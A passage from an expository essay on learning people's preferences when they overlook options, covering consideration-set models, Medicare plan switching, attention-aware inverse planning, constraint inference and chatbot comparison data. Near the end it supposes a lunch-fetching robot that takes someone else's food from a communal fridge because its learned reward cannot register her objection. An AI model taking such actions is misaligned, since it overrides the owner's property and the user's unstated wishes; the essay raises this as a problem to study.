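In another version, the chance that a person notices each rival depends on that rival's price. The two versions can be combined, so that people who look beyond the default compare only some of the plans. With a default and ten rivals, the learner then has 55 differences in price responses from which to infer 11 changes in attention, and can use the extra differences to test the model.

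Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods, and the researchers made expensive goods more likely to appear. They then estimated the students' preferences without using the record of what each screen had shown. A standard model that assumed all ten goods were available put the effect of price at −0.05, compared with −0.17 when the actual screens were used. Students chose expensive goods more often because those goods appeared more often, which made the students seem less sensitive to price than they were. The limited-consideration model gave −0.20 or −0.16, depending on the method of estimation. Its estimates of the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing were 0.14 and 0.13, close to the true value of 0.15.

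The experiment shows that the method can separate attention from preference when attention works as the model assumes. But the researchers generated the screens from that model, so the result isn't evidence that people's own attention works this way.

They then applied it to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for elderly people. In data on 79,286 people from 2008 and 2009, the average person had about 12 plans to choose from, and 93.7 per cent kept the plan they had. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans, as the model predicts if a price rise prompts people to consider other plans.

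Under a standard model, so few people switch plans because they dislike switching enough to pay $1,224 to avoid it. When Abaluck and Adams-Prassl allowed for limited consideration, this estimate fell to $287. They estimate that only about 15 per cent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and that those who did considered about seven plans. The average across everyone was 1.97 plans. Allowing for limited consideration also reversed the inferred attitude to financial risk, from liking it to disliking it.

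These figures matter for a proposal to move people automatically into cheaper plans and let them opt out. The researchers estimate that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

No record shows which plans people considered, so nobody can check the Medicare estimates as the researchers checked the bookstore ones. The method attributes every asymmetry to attention, so it would give wrong estimates if, for example, people cared more about a dollar in their own plan's price than in a rival plan's. It can also miss inattention altogether, because price responses stay symmetric if people overlook a plan equally often whatever its price. For the same reason, it would not detect that the peanut shopper never looks at the lower shelf.

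*Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes conditions under which a learner could detect people like her. Under these conditions, some people consider only one of two options, some consider only the other, and the rest consider both, in proportions that don't depend on price or quality. Suppose that 80 per cent of shoppers see only the flashy peanuts and 5 per cent see only the plain ones. The plain packet's share of sales rises towards 20 per cent as it becomes almost free, and falls towards 5 per cent as it becomes extremely expensive. From these two limits, the learner can work out how many people overlook each packet. It therefore needs data from extreme conditions in which almost everyone who compares the two makes the same choice. It must also be sure that extreme prices don't themselves attract attention, an effect that Abaluck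 and Adams-Prassl's method requires.

All these methods treat an option as either considered or not. But a person may consider an insurance plan and overlook its deductible, the amount she pays before the insurance starts paying. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models people who attend to only some attributes. The model covers choices from every combination of options and attributes, but a learner can recover its parameters using only choices in which people see one or two options and a single attribute. An experimenter or a website can collect such data by controlling what people see, but a learner that watches people in an ordinary shop cannot.

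### When people notice what they like

People are probably more likely to notice options they would like, as the studies of dinners and months suggest. This need not be a problem for a learner that watches one person with stable preferences. Manzini and Mariotti's model allows better options to have higher consideration probabilities, and the removal test allows a person to choose what to inspect based on what she expects to like.

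The problem arises when a learner pools people with different preferences. If half the residents of a town love jazz and hear about every concert, while the other half dislike it and never hear of one, half the town will attend. A learner that assumes everyone has the same preferences and that attention is random could conclude that everyone loves jazz but only half heard about the concert. It would then predict that the whole town would come if every home got a leaflet, when nobody new would.

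Abaluck and Adams-Prassl let people differ in their preferences, and let price and quality affect both attention and preference. But they assume that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved influences on preference. A friend's recommendation could violate this assumption by making someone both notice a plan and like it more. They can relax the assumption only with additional data on something that affects attention or preference but not both. Advertising is a common candidate, but it has the same drawback as in the chocolate data.

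*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* assumes only that people consider at least a certain number of options, and it allows any relationship between attention and preference. As a result, the analyst usually gets a range instead of a single estimate. In the jazz town, an analyst using attendance alone could conclude only that between 50 and 100 per cent of residents would go if they all knew about the concert.

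## Estimating limits of attention from sequences of actions

A purchase is a single choice, but a driver makes dozens on one trip, and a learner can look for an explanation that fits them all. Suppose a driver steers around three traffic cones and drives over three patches of ice. A generally careless driver, who hits each hazard half the time, would produce this pattern 1.6 per cent of the time. A driver who avoids cones 95 per cent of the time but doesn't notice ice, and so drives over it 95 per cent of the time, would produce it 74 per cent of the time. Together, the six actions favour the second explanation by 47 to 1, while driving over one patch favours it by less than 2 to 1.

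A driver who enjoys skidding could also produce this pattern, and observing more driving can't rule out every such alternative unless the learner assumes something about how people plan. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Sounak Banerjee and colleagues state one set of assumptions and use it to estimate what a person tends to ignore.

### Planning with part of the scene

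They start from *value-guided construal*, a theory of planning that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2022. A *construal* is the set of objects a person takes into account when she plans. Someone overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car in front and the car in the next lane. She can ignore a car parked at the roadside, because it doesn't affect her best plan.

In the model, the person picks a construal *C* and then follows π_C, the policy that would be best if the objects in *C* were the only ones there. The value of representing the scene this way is

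$$\text{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$

where *V*(*s*, π_C) is how well the policy does in the real situation, with every object present, and |*C*| is the number of objects she has to keep in mind. Banerjee and colleagues add biases towards or against particular kinds of object:

$$P_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big)$$

Here φ_i might count the patches of ice in the construal, and λ_i is then her bias for ice. This bias may be positive for someone who learned to drive in North Dakota and negative for someone from southern California.

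Suppose a trip is worth 90 to a driver who considers a patch of ice and 86 to one who ignores it. Subtracting 1 for the effort of considering the ice leaves a gain of 3, so an unbiased driver considers it on 95 per cent of trips. A driver with a bias of −10 considers it on about one trip in a thousand.

The learner looks for the biases that make the observed path most probable:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

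In the model, she keeps the same construal for the whole trip, so the calculation is the same as for a shopper who either always or never considers the plain peanuts.

Suppose drivers cross the ice 5 per cent of the time when they notice it and 95 per cent of the time when they don't. If a driver crosses it on eight trips out of ten, the best estimate is that she notices it on one trip in six, which puts her bias at −4.6.

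The theory works better as a description of which construals people end up with than as an account of how they reach them, because a driver can't work out that an object is safe to ignore without first thinking about it. Even as a description, it suits familiar hazards better than options a person has never heard of, since experience can't have taught her that those options are useless. The model can represent her failure to consider them only by giving her a strong bias against them.

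### Simulated drivers

The researchers first tested the method on a small grid. An agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip, and lost 10 for hitting a cone. Ice carried no penalty in itself, but a car on ice slid sideways 40 per cent of the time. In one scene, an agent with a moderate bias against noticing ice crossed the first patch and avoided the second, while an agent with a strong bias crossed both and risked sliding into parked cars.

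They then simulated 1,000 agents with random biases for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the learner 125 trajectories from each, five in each of 25 scenes. It recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was much less accurate about parked cars. If ignoring a parked car would lose an agent 100 points on average, the agent will almost certainly notice it whether its bias is −50 or +50, so both biases produce the same driving. The method is therefore least accurate for the oversights that would do the most harm, because the theory predicts that people rarely make them.

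Banerjee and colleagues also applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to 100 trajectories from an agent that tended to ignore ice. They supplied the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and fitted a reward for being on ice, a separate reward for ice between cones, the discount factor and how often the agent made mistakes. The fitted agent still didn't reproduce the behaviour. The original agent used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted one used the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

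This is probably because the fitted agent allows for skidding on ice, however much it likes ice, while an agent that ignores ice does not. The researchers chose this scene to show that the standard method can fail, so the result doesn't measure how often it would.

For a more realistic test, they picked ten traffic scenes, recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, in which the cars had to respond to each other. A trained driving program controlled one car in a simulator, while the others followed their recorded paths. In one motorway scene, the program drove almost normally when it could see only the vehicle ahead, but drove straight on and crashed when it could see only a vehicle behind.

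The researchers simulated 215 agents with different biases about which vehicles to notice, based on each vehicle's position, its heading and whether it was getting closer. The learner reliably recovered these biases from 80 nine-second drives, or 12 minutes of driving. But each agent noticed only one other vehicle per drive. With 15 vehicles in a scene, the learner has 15 construals to check, but it would have 32,768 if agents could notice any combination of vehicles.

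In both sets of tests, the learner knew the rewards, and the agents were simulated from the same model the learner was fitting. Twelve minutes is therefore enough for an agent that follows the theory exactly, but nobody yet knows how much time the learner would need with a human driver. Real drivers also change what they attend to during a trip, which this version of the model doesn't allow.

### Ignoring an object and ignoring an action

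A driver who ignores ice overestimates how safe it is to drive straight ahead, but her considered set still includes every way of turning the wheel. Some objects, however, make actions possible. A driver who doesn't notice a turning can't consider taking it, just as the shopper who missed the plain packet couldn't consider buying it.

A model of ignored objects can represent some unconsidered actions but not others. For example, it can't represent a woman who walks to work never thinking of asking a friend for a lift, because she hasn't overlooked anything along her route.

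Suppose a driver takes the main road to work every morning and passes the turning to a quicker back road. Using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, we would conclude that she dislikes the back road. If we knew she wanted to save time, we could use a method that models attention to infer instead that she doesn't notice the turning.

### A shop she thinks is closed

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer a person's preferences together with her beliefs, how often she makes mistakes and how steeply she discounts the future. They model discounting as hyperbolic. For example, someone who divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

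In one example, a man sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. He may have been tempted, or he may have wanted doughnuts all along and not known that a nearer branch was open. On another trip, he takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests he knows he would give in to temptation.

Over three trips, he ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A learner that ignores temptation would infer that he prefers doughnuts. The researchers' model gave a 59 per cent probability that he prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people they asked agreed.

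The learner takes the map and the list of possible moves as given, so it can't represent the driver as never having thought of the back road. At best, it can represent her as believing the road is closed. This is often good enough to infer what she wants. Evans and colleagues found that if a person doesn't expect a noodle shop to be open, her route is no evidence about whether she likes noodles, and the same is true if she has never heard of the shop.

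But the two explanations predict different behaviour when more is at stake. Someone who thinks a road is probably closed may check it if it could save her an hour, while someone who has never thought of the road won't check, however much time it would save.

### Journeys made of routines

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe someone who has to cross a city and chooses only between walking and taking a taxi, because both have worked well before. It may not occur to her to borrow a friend's bicycle, though that might be fastest. If she takes a taxi, Cundy and Filan don't want a learner to conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis.

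Their model treats each routine as one long action and assumes the person chooses among routines and single steps according to the Boltzmann choice model. The learner observes only the steps, so it adds up the probabilities of every combination of routines and steps that could have produced them. It takes β as given and infers the reward function.

They tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid where up to five squares were free to enter, perhaps because they had little traffic. A driver who is used to going to her workplace might deliver a passenger by driving there first and then doubling back. The learner was given five trips and told that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares, but not which routines she had. It assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward function, one of about 6.7 million candidates. A learner that ignored routines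 assigned it less than 0.03, and in a related test that probability fell as the learner was given more trips.

There are only about 700 ways to choose up to three routines from 16. Cundy and Filan also applied the model to people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. The best fit there had about 150 routines, such as "get to the page on the United States". They had to choose these in advance from the most visited pages, because their method for inferring unknown routines wouldn't scale to that many.

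If the learner finds that the commuter has a routine for driving to work along the main road, the fact that she drives past the turning is weaker evidence that she dislikes the back road. But the model still includes every individual action in the set of options she considers. Whenever she isn't in the middle of a routine, the learner assumes that she compares turning off with driving on, so it may still mistake some options she overlooked for options she didn't want.

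### Forbidden or never considered

Another approach holds the person's wants fixed and infers what she can't do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a known reward function and a prediction of how people would behave if nothing were off limits. They then look for common predicted behaviour that never occurs. If a constraint *C* would rule out a share *q* of the predicted paths, and a person takes *N* paths that all respect it, then

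$$\frac{P(\text{paths} \mid C)}{P(\text{paths} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^{N}$$

If the learner expected the driver to take the back road on 60 per cent of mornings and she never takes it in ten mornings, assuming that the road is off limits makes her behaviour about 9,500 times more probable. If it expected her to take the road on 1 per cent of mornings, the same assumption makes her behaviour only 1.1 times more probable. This is why the method missed some real constraints in a simulated grid, including a ban on a diagonal move away from the goal that nobody would have made anyway.

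If no observed path breaks a constraint, adding it never lowers the probability of the data, so the best-fitting explanation would always be that everything the person didn't do was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next improves the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of this trade-off that penalizes larger sets of constraints.

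They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had already estimated the reward function from people crossing the same space when it was empty, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as off limits.

Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for both what is prohibited and what is physically impossible, such as breaking a speed limit or accelerating faster than the engine allows. An action that a person never considers also has a probability of zero, so a learner can't distinguish it from the other two. It could conclude that the driver isn't allowed on the back road when she has never noticed it. It could also mistake a dislike for a prohibition. If the fixed reward function counts only journey time, and she avoids the back road because it is narrow and dark,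 the learner can explain her choice only as a constraint.

The method also requires that nobody ever breaks a constraint. If the driver thinks of the back road one morning and takes it, the learner has to drop the constraint, even if the driver overlooks the road on all other mornings.

### People who are still learning

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider people who don't yet know what they like or how to get it. An observer infers their reward function from actions that may start out poor, under a fixed assumption about how quickly they improve.

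The first assumption is only that a person's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, approaches zero over time. The learner can then find her best action but not how much she values the others. If she always takes the main road, she may value only that road or like every road equally. The assumption also fails for the driver who never notices the back road, because she loses the same few minutes every morning. A learner that relied on this assumption would wrongly conclude that the main road was best for her.

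Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider someone who follows the Boltzmann choice model using estimates that improve over time. They show that the learner can recover her whole reward function from how often she takes each action. But this guarantee holds only after she has tried every action, so it would never apply to the driver.

People who are still learning can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than people who have finished learning. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) describe a choice between two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. Someone who is still learning will tend to repeat an action that got her an apple if she likes apples, and to switch if she doesn't.

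The driver's first trip on the back road could be similarly informative. If she keeps using it afterwards, she probably hadn't been avoiding it on purpose. A learner that assumed her policy was fixed would average her later trips with those from the months when she drove past the turning.

### Testing the explanation

One way to check the method is to simulate people whose wants and oversights are known and see whether it recovers them. If it can't, its estimates for real people, such as a driver's bias about parked cars, would be unreliable even if the theory were correct.

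Simulating people who don't fit the model is also useful. Giles and Chan did this in a grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 per cent. When the simulated person was learning but the inference method assumed a fixed policy, the probability of the true reward function was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. Allowing for learning but getting the details wrong did much less harm. In one case, the probability of the true reward function reached at least 20 per cent under most of the assumptions they tried. A modeller could similarly simulate a driver who never notices the turning, apply a method for inferring prohibitions to her trips, and check the result.

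The second check is to compare rival explanations, including the possibility that the person had information the learner lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, a learner might infer that B is better and that doctors make mistakes a quarter of the time. A learner that allows for restricted action sets might instead infer that doctors think of A only a quarter of the time.

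Benac and colleagues' method finds, for each patient, the smallest change to the reward function that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. For real intensive-care records, the average change was 13.7 when the learner was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded variables. With all the variables, these changes raised the share of treatments the model matched from 63 to 89 per cent. However, the model was tested on the same treatments used to fit the changes, so the improvement is not evidence that it could predict new ones. Benac and colleagues also assume that the doctors are experts acting well, so their method would attribute a forgotten treatment to missing information.

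Second opinions could help distinguish these explanations. If the doctors are responding to blood pressure, two doctors who examine the same patient should always agree. If each doctor gives A to a random quarter of patients, whether by mistake or because it happens to come to mind, they will agree only 62.5 per cent of the time.

The third check is to predict what people do in situations the learner hasn't seen. Cundy and Filan fitted their model to half of the Wikispeedia games and tested it on the other half. Given the first part of a player's path, the learner had to pick the player's target from two articles. Including routines raised its accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, though an earlier method with hand-designed features did better.

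Predicting more of the same behaviour is a weak test of whether a model has correctly inferred what people want. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. A better test is a situation where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. The table shows what the driver might do if the main road closed for a day.

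| Why she has been passing the turning | While the main road is closed | After it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the back road | Takes the back road | Returns to the main road |
| She isn't allowed to use it | Finds another way or stays at home | Returns to the main road |
| She has been following a routine | Takes the back road | May return to the main road |
| She had never noticed it | Takes it if she finds it | Keeps using it |
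| She thought it was closed | Takes it if she finds out it is open | Keeps using it |

If she returns to the main road after the closure, the learner can't yet distinguish dislike of the back road from routine. It could use data from a morning when she sets off from a friend's house, where her usual routine doesn't apply. If she takes the back road then, she probably doesn't dislike it. If she instead keeps using the back road after the closure, she almost certainly didn't dislike it before, but her driving still doesn't show whether she had never noticed it or had thought it was closed.

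## Offering options the person had not considered

A learner that only watches a driver can't tell whether she dislikes the back road or has never noticed it until something like roadworks makes her consider it. If the learner can talk to her, it can mention the road and see whether she takes it. Similarly, a learner studying shoppers can rearrange a shelf so that they notice a product they had overlooked.

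### Pointing at the lower shelf

The peanut shopper is again equally likely to want value or to like packaging. The flashy packet is worth 1 to her either way, the plain one is worth 2 if she wants value and 0 if she likes packaging, and β is 1. This time someone puts both packets in front of her, and she takes the plain one. She would do this 73 per cent of the time if she wanted value and 27 per cent if she liked packaging, so the probability that she wants value rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

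Her unprompted purchases can't change the learner's beliefs this much. In the earlier example, where she probably never considered the plain packet, her purchases multiplied the learner's odds on what she wants by at most 1.25, however many times she bought the flashy one. One choice between two packets she has certainly seen multiplies those odds by 2.7.

The learner has to record that it pointed out the plain packet. Otherwise, after a run of flashy purchases, it may infer that she had always seen the plain packet and rejected it. It would then assign a probability close to 1 to her liking packaging, as in the earlier example of a single plain purchase.

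Asking her what she noticed gives the learner a different kind of evidence. Suppose she has bought the flashy packet once, there was a 20 per cent chance that she would consider the plain one, and she answers correctly nine times in ten, since people's reports of what they considered are patchy. If she says she didn't notice the plain packet, the learner goes back to even odds about what she wants. If she says she did, it becomes 62 per cent confident that she likes packaging. So a "no" keeps the learner from drawing a false conclusion but doesn't tell it which packet she would prefer. A question that names the plain packet also points it out to her, so she will know about it the next time she buys, even if the learner didn't intend that. The learner can avoid this by asking "What were you choosing between?"

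The shop could also take the flashy packet off the shelf for a day. If leaving without nuts is worth 0 to her and she finds the plain packet, she will buy it 88 per cent of the time if she wants value and half the time if she likes packaging. Buying it raises the probability that she wants value to only 64 per cent. The advantage is that nobody has recommended anything to her, and she will know about both packets when the flashy one returns. If she walks out, though, the learner can't tell whether she rejected the plain packet or still hasn't seen it.

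### What a refusal means

The shopper can judge peanuts at a glance, but many useful suggestions take work to judge. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite of her code that would improve it, because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that proposes changes to a user who accepts or refuses each one. The chance that she accepts is

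$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here Δ*V* is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has now, and *d* is how far apart the two are. The function *g* turns that distance into difficulty, ρ is how strongly difficulty puts her off, and κ is how consistently she responds. The formula comes from the prior model described earlier. The prior is now the answer she would give without thinking, and it puts more weight on refusal as the proposed change gets bigger.

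Suppose an assistant suggests a new insurance plan to a customer, and she refuses it. κ is 1, and the plan's difficulty *g*(*d*) is 4. There are two equally likely explanations. She might gain 3 from the plan but lose 1 for each unit of difficulty, or she might find the plan easy to judge and be 1 worse off with it. On either explanation she would accept 27 per cent of the time, so her refusal doesn't favour one over the other. The assistant then offers the same plan with a one-page comparison that cuts the difficulty to 1. She would now accept 88 per cent of the time on the first explanation and still 27 per cent on the second. If she accepts, the probability that the plan suits her rises from 50 to 77 per cent, and if she refuses again, it falls to 14 per cent.

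Zhu and his co-authors also ask which proposals help the assistant learn most about ρ. Her answer to a tiny change is poor evidence, because difficulty hardly affects it, and so is her answer to an enormous change, because she will almost certainly refuse it whatever ρ is. In their example, the gain equals the distance, the difficulty is the distance squared, and ρ is 0.5. She is as likely to accept as to refuse a proposal at a distance of 2. But her answer provides the most evidence at a distance of about 3, where she would accept only 17 per cent of the time, and it provides about three times as much there as at a distance of 2. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the most informative proposal is always one she is more likely to refuse than accept. An assistant rewarded for its acceptance rate would avoid such proposals. This result is about learning ρ, and a different proposal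 may be best for learning what she likes.

### Options seen but not compared

Putting two options side by side doesn't ensure that the person notices how they differ. This matters for chatbots, because developers train many of them on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such comparisons by letting the usual β vary from one question to the next:

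$$\log \frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value she would see if she examined both options carefully, β is how much of that difference affects her choice, and η is any pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value, such as its position on the screen. People may split evenly because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few of them spot. Standard methods treat both cases as near-ties.

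If the number of nuts is in small print on the back, β might be 0.1 even with both packets in the shopper's hands. Choosing the plain one would then raise the probability that she wants value from 50 to 52 per cent. Collecting more choices helps, but slowly. By Xing's lower bound, a learner that must identify the better of two options with at most a 5 per cent chance of error needs at least 4 choices when β and Δ are both 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1.

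Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and most people choose the better option in every pair. The difference between B and C is easy to see, so B beats C by a wide margin, while A beats each of the others narrowly. In Xing's example, the log odds are five times as large for B against C as for the other two pairs. A learner that assumes equal attention and fits one score to each option then ranks B above A. A more flexible reward model would not fix this, since Xing proves that any set of values fits the choices if the learner can choose η for each pair.

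Some evidence suggests that this happens with real chatbot ratings. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between pairs drawn from 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance variation. No set of scores could account for 4.2 per cent of the pattern in the votes, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance. But the votes pooled many people and many kinds of question, which could produce the same result without any lapse of attention. The excess also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

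Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, but a single choice carried almost none (0.0001 bits). A learner that offers an option should therefore record how long the person takes to answer. A quick refusal of an unfamiliar option could still mean either that the person saw at once that it was bad or that she didn't try to judge it, and knowing what she looked at would help to distinguish the two.

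### When the offer changes the answer

The calculation for the two packets assumed that pointing affects only what the shopper considers, but she may also take it as advice. If pointing at the plain packet adds 1 to its appeal, she will choose it 88 per cent of the time if she wants value and 50 per cent if she likes packaging. When she chooses it, the probability that she wants value rises to 64 per cent, but a learner that ignores its own influence will wrongly estimate 73 per cent.

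People can respond to an AI system even when it recommends nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people that used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. The researchers told participants that Box A held $1, and that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. They also told participants that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. No AI system had actually made a prediction. In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents. Across the first two experiments, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39.

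Participants had both choices in front of them, although the title suggests that the prediction removed possibilities from their minds. The prediction probably changed how they compared the two, and many philosophers think that taking one box is reasonable if the predictor is good. The effect may be much weaker with a shopping assistant, whose guess doesn't decide what is in the packet. Human predictions can also produce the effect. In a third experiment with everyday stories, people chose the equivalent of one box in 11 per cent of cases with no prediction, 27 per cent after an AI prediction and 37 per cent after a human expert's. Still, if a learner tells a person what it expects her to choose and she then chooses it, her choice is weaker evidence than it seems.

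One-sided presentation may have a similar effect. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked for at least seven minutes to an animated, aged version of themselves who had taken one of the paths. About 18 per cent of those who met only the future self from the first option switched to that option, compared with 8 per cent of a control group who thought the decision over alone. For the second option, the figures were 15 and 5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so it is plausible but unproven here that people shift towards whichever option the system presents.

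### Whether suggestions widen or narrow the set

The same experiment offers the most direct evidence on the effect of widening people's options. Forty people also met a future self who had taken a third path, which a language model had invented from their stated goals. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who enjoyed teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the forty (20 per cent) chose the third path, while one of the 37 in the control group chose something other than their original two options.

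Those eight people were willing to take up an option that someone else had suggested. We don't know whether they would have been better off with it, and the researchers had designed every future self to describe a path that turned out well. No group simply read the third option on a page, so we also can't separate the value of the idea from the persuasiveness of an aged face speaking in the participant's own voice.

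Asking questions may widen people's ideas more than supplying answers. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts. In one group, a language model rewrote each person's first idea. In another, it suggested alternatives and improvements. In a third, it offered facts and analogies from other fields and then asked questions. One participant in the third group first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras work in the dark, the participant changed the idea to a security system.

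In an exploratory comparison, the researchers used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each idea lay from the average of the group's first ideas. In the question group, refined ideas lay 0.07 further from that average than first ideas did. They lay 0.03 closer in the suggestion group and 0.09 closer in the rewriting group. Rewriting produced the largest gain in expert-rated quality, but in a sample of conversations 90 per cent of people accepted the rewrite without developing it. People who chatted freely with an ordinary model ended up with ideas as varied as the question group's, so AI help doesn't always make ideas less varied.

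Other research mostly finds that AI help makes people's ideas less varied. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which people who used an image generator often copied what it showed them, and produced less varied and less original designs than people who searched for images or had no help. It also describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual stories more creative but more like one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds that people working without AI still produce the most diverse product ideas, although some ways of instructing a model reduce the gap.

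These measures compare ideas across a group, not the options that one person considers. If everyone in a town is choosing between two restaurants and a chatbot suggests the same third one to all of them, each person considers more options, but the town as a whole may eat at fewer places. The extra option should help a learner infer what one person wants, but someone responsible for the whole town might not welcome it.

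When people shop, a chatbot's suggestions can entirely replace the options they would have thought of themselves. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) uses the term "generated set" for the few brands a chatbot returns when someone asks what to buy. This set tells a learner which options the person saw, but the brands and their order can change when someone repeats the question, so the learner needs the list from each occasion. According to *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), language models also tend to favour global brands over local ones and popular items over obscure ones. A learner that treats purchases from these lists as evidence of taste will therefore overestimate how much people prefer popular items.

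Offering more options doesn't always help. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues for several recommendations instead of one, so that people can correct a system that has misread them, but warns that too many can overload people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites a field experiment in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly because they discouraged people from starting to look. So if a learner offered forty kinds of nuts and the shopper bought none, it would have little reason to think the shopper disliked all forty.

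### The feature that cancels

So far the learner has offered options the person could have found herself. An AI system that acts on her behalf may also find actions she would never have considered, and it may be unable to infer from her past choices whether she would want them.

Sally, the student choosing lunch, could take food from the communal fridge, but this never occurs to her. Suppose a robot has watched her choose restaurants for years and now fetches her lunch. It describes each option by a list of features, such as taste, price and distance, and gives each feature a weight, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). One feature, *f*, is whether the food belongs to somebody else. The reward is then

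$$r(a) = w_f\, f(a) + u(a)$$

where *w_f* is how much Sally cares about that feature and *u* covers everything else. If every option in her considered set *C* has the same level *c* of the feature, the Boltzmann choice model gives

$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f c}\, e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a' \in C} e^{\beta w_f c}\, e^{\beta u(a')}} = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a' \in C} e^{\beta u(a')}}$$

The factor containing *w_f* appears in every term and cancels. Her choice is equally likely whether she abhors theft or doesn't mind it, so under Bayes' rule the robot's belief about *w_f* doesn't change, even after a thousand lunches. This holds even if the level differs from day to day, as long as all the options she considers on any one day have the same level.

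The robot can get around the cancellation, but only by using something other than choices among these options. If its prior links the weights, perhaps by assuming that people who care about price care less about property, then learning about price changes its belief about theft. That change is only as reliable as the assumed link. Sally's choices also become informative if she sometimes considers an option with a different level of the feature. For example, a vegetarian who considers only restaurants that serve meat on every plate, and often skips lunch, gives some evidence about meat. That Sally never thinks of the fridge might also be evidence, since what people value affects what comes to mind, but the experiments with months suggest that this evidence is weak.

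The robot would rate the fridge highly because the food is free, tasty and a few steps away, which are features it has learned that Sally wants. Armstrong warned that modellers who get used to short action lists may come to expect an AI to be limited in the same way. An intelligent robot acting in the world would have actions available that no person has, including some that are hard for us to imagine. Speed alone can turn a familiar action into a new one. Sally has phoned a restaurant to book a table, but she has never considered phoning two hundred in a minute and holding a table at each.

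*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) deals with a related gap in instructions. A designer writes a reward function for a robot with ordinary ground in mind, and the robot then comes across lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would have produced similar behaviour in the environment the designer was thinking of. Functions that penalise lava and functions that ignore it would have produced similar behaviour there, so the robot remains uncertain about lava instead of assuming that it has zero weight in the reward.

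### Keeping to the familiar, extrapolating or asking

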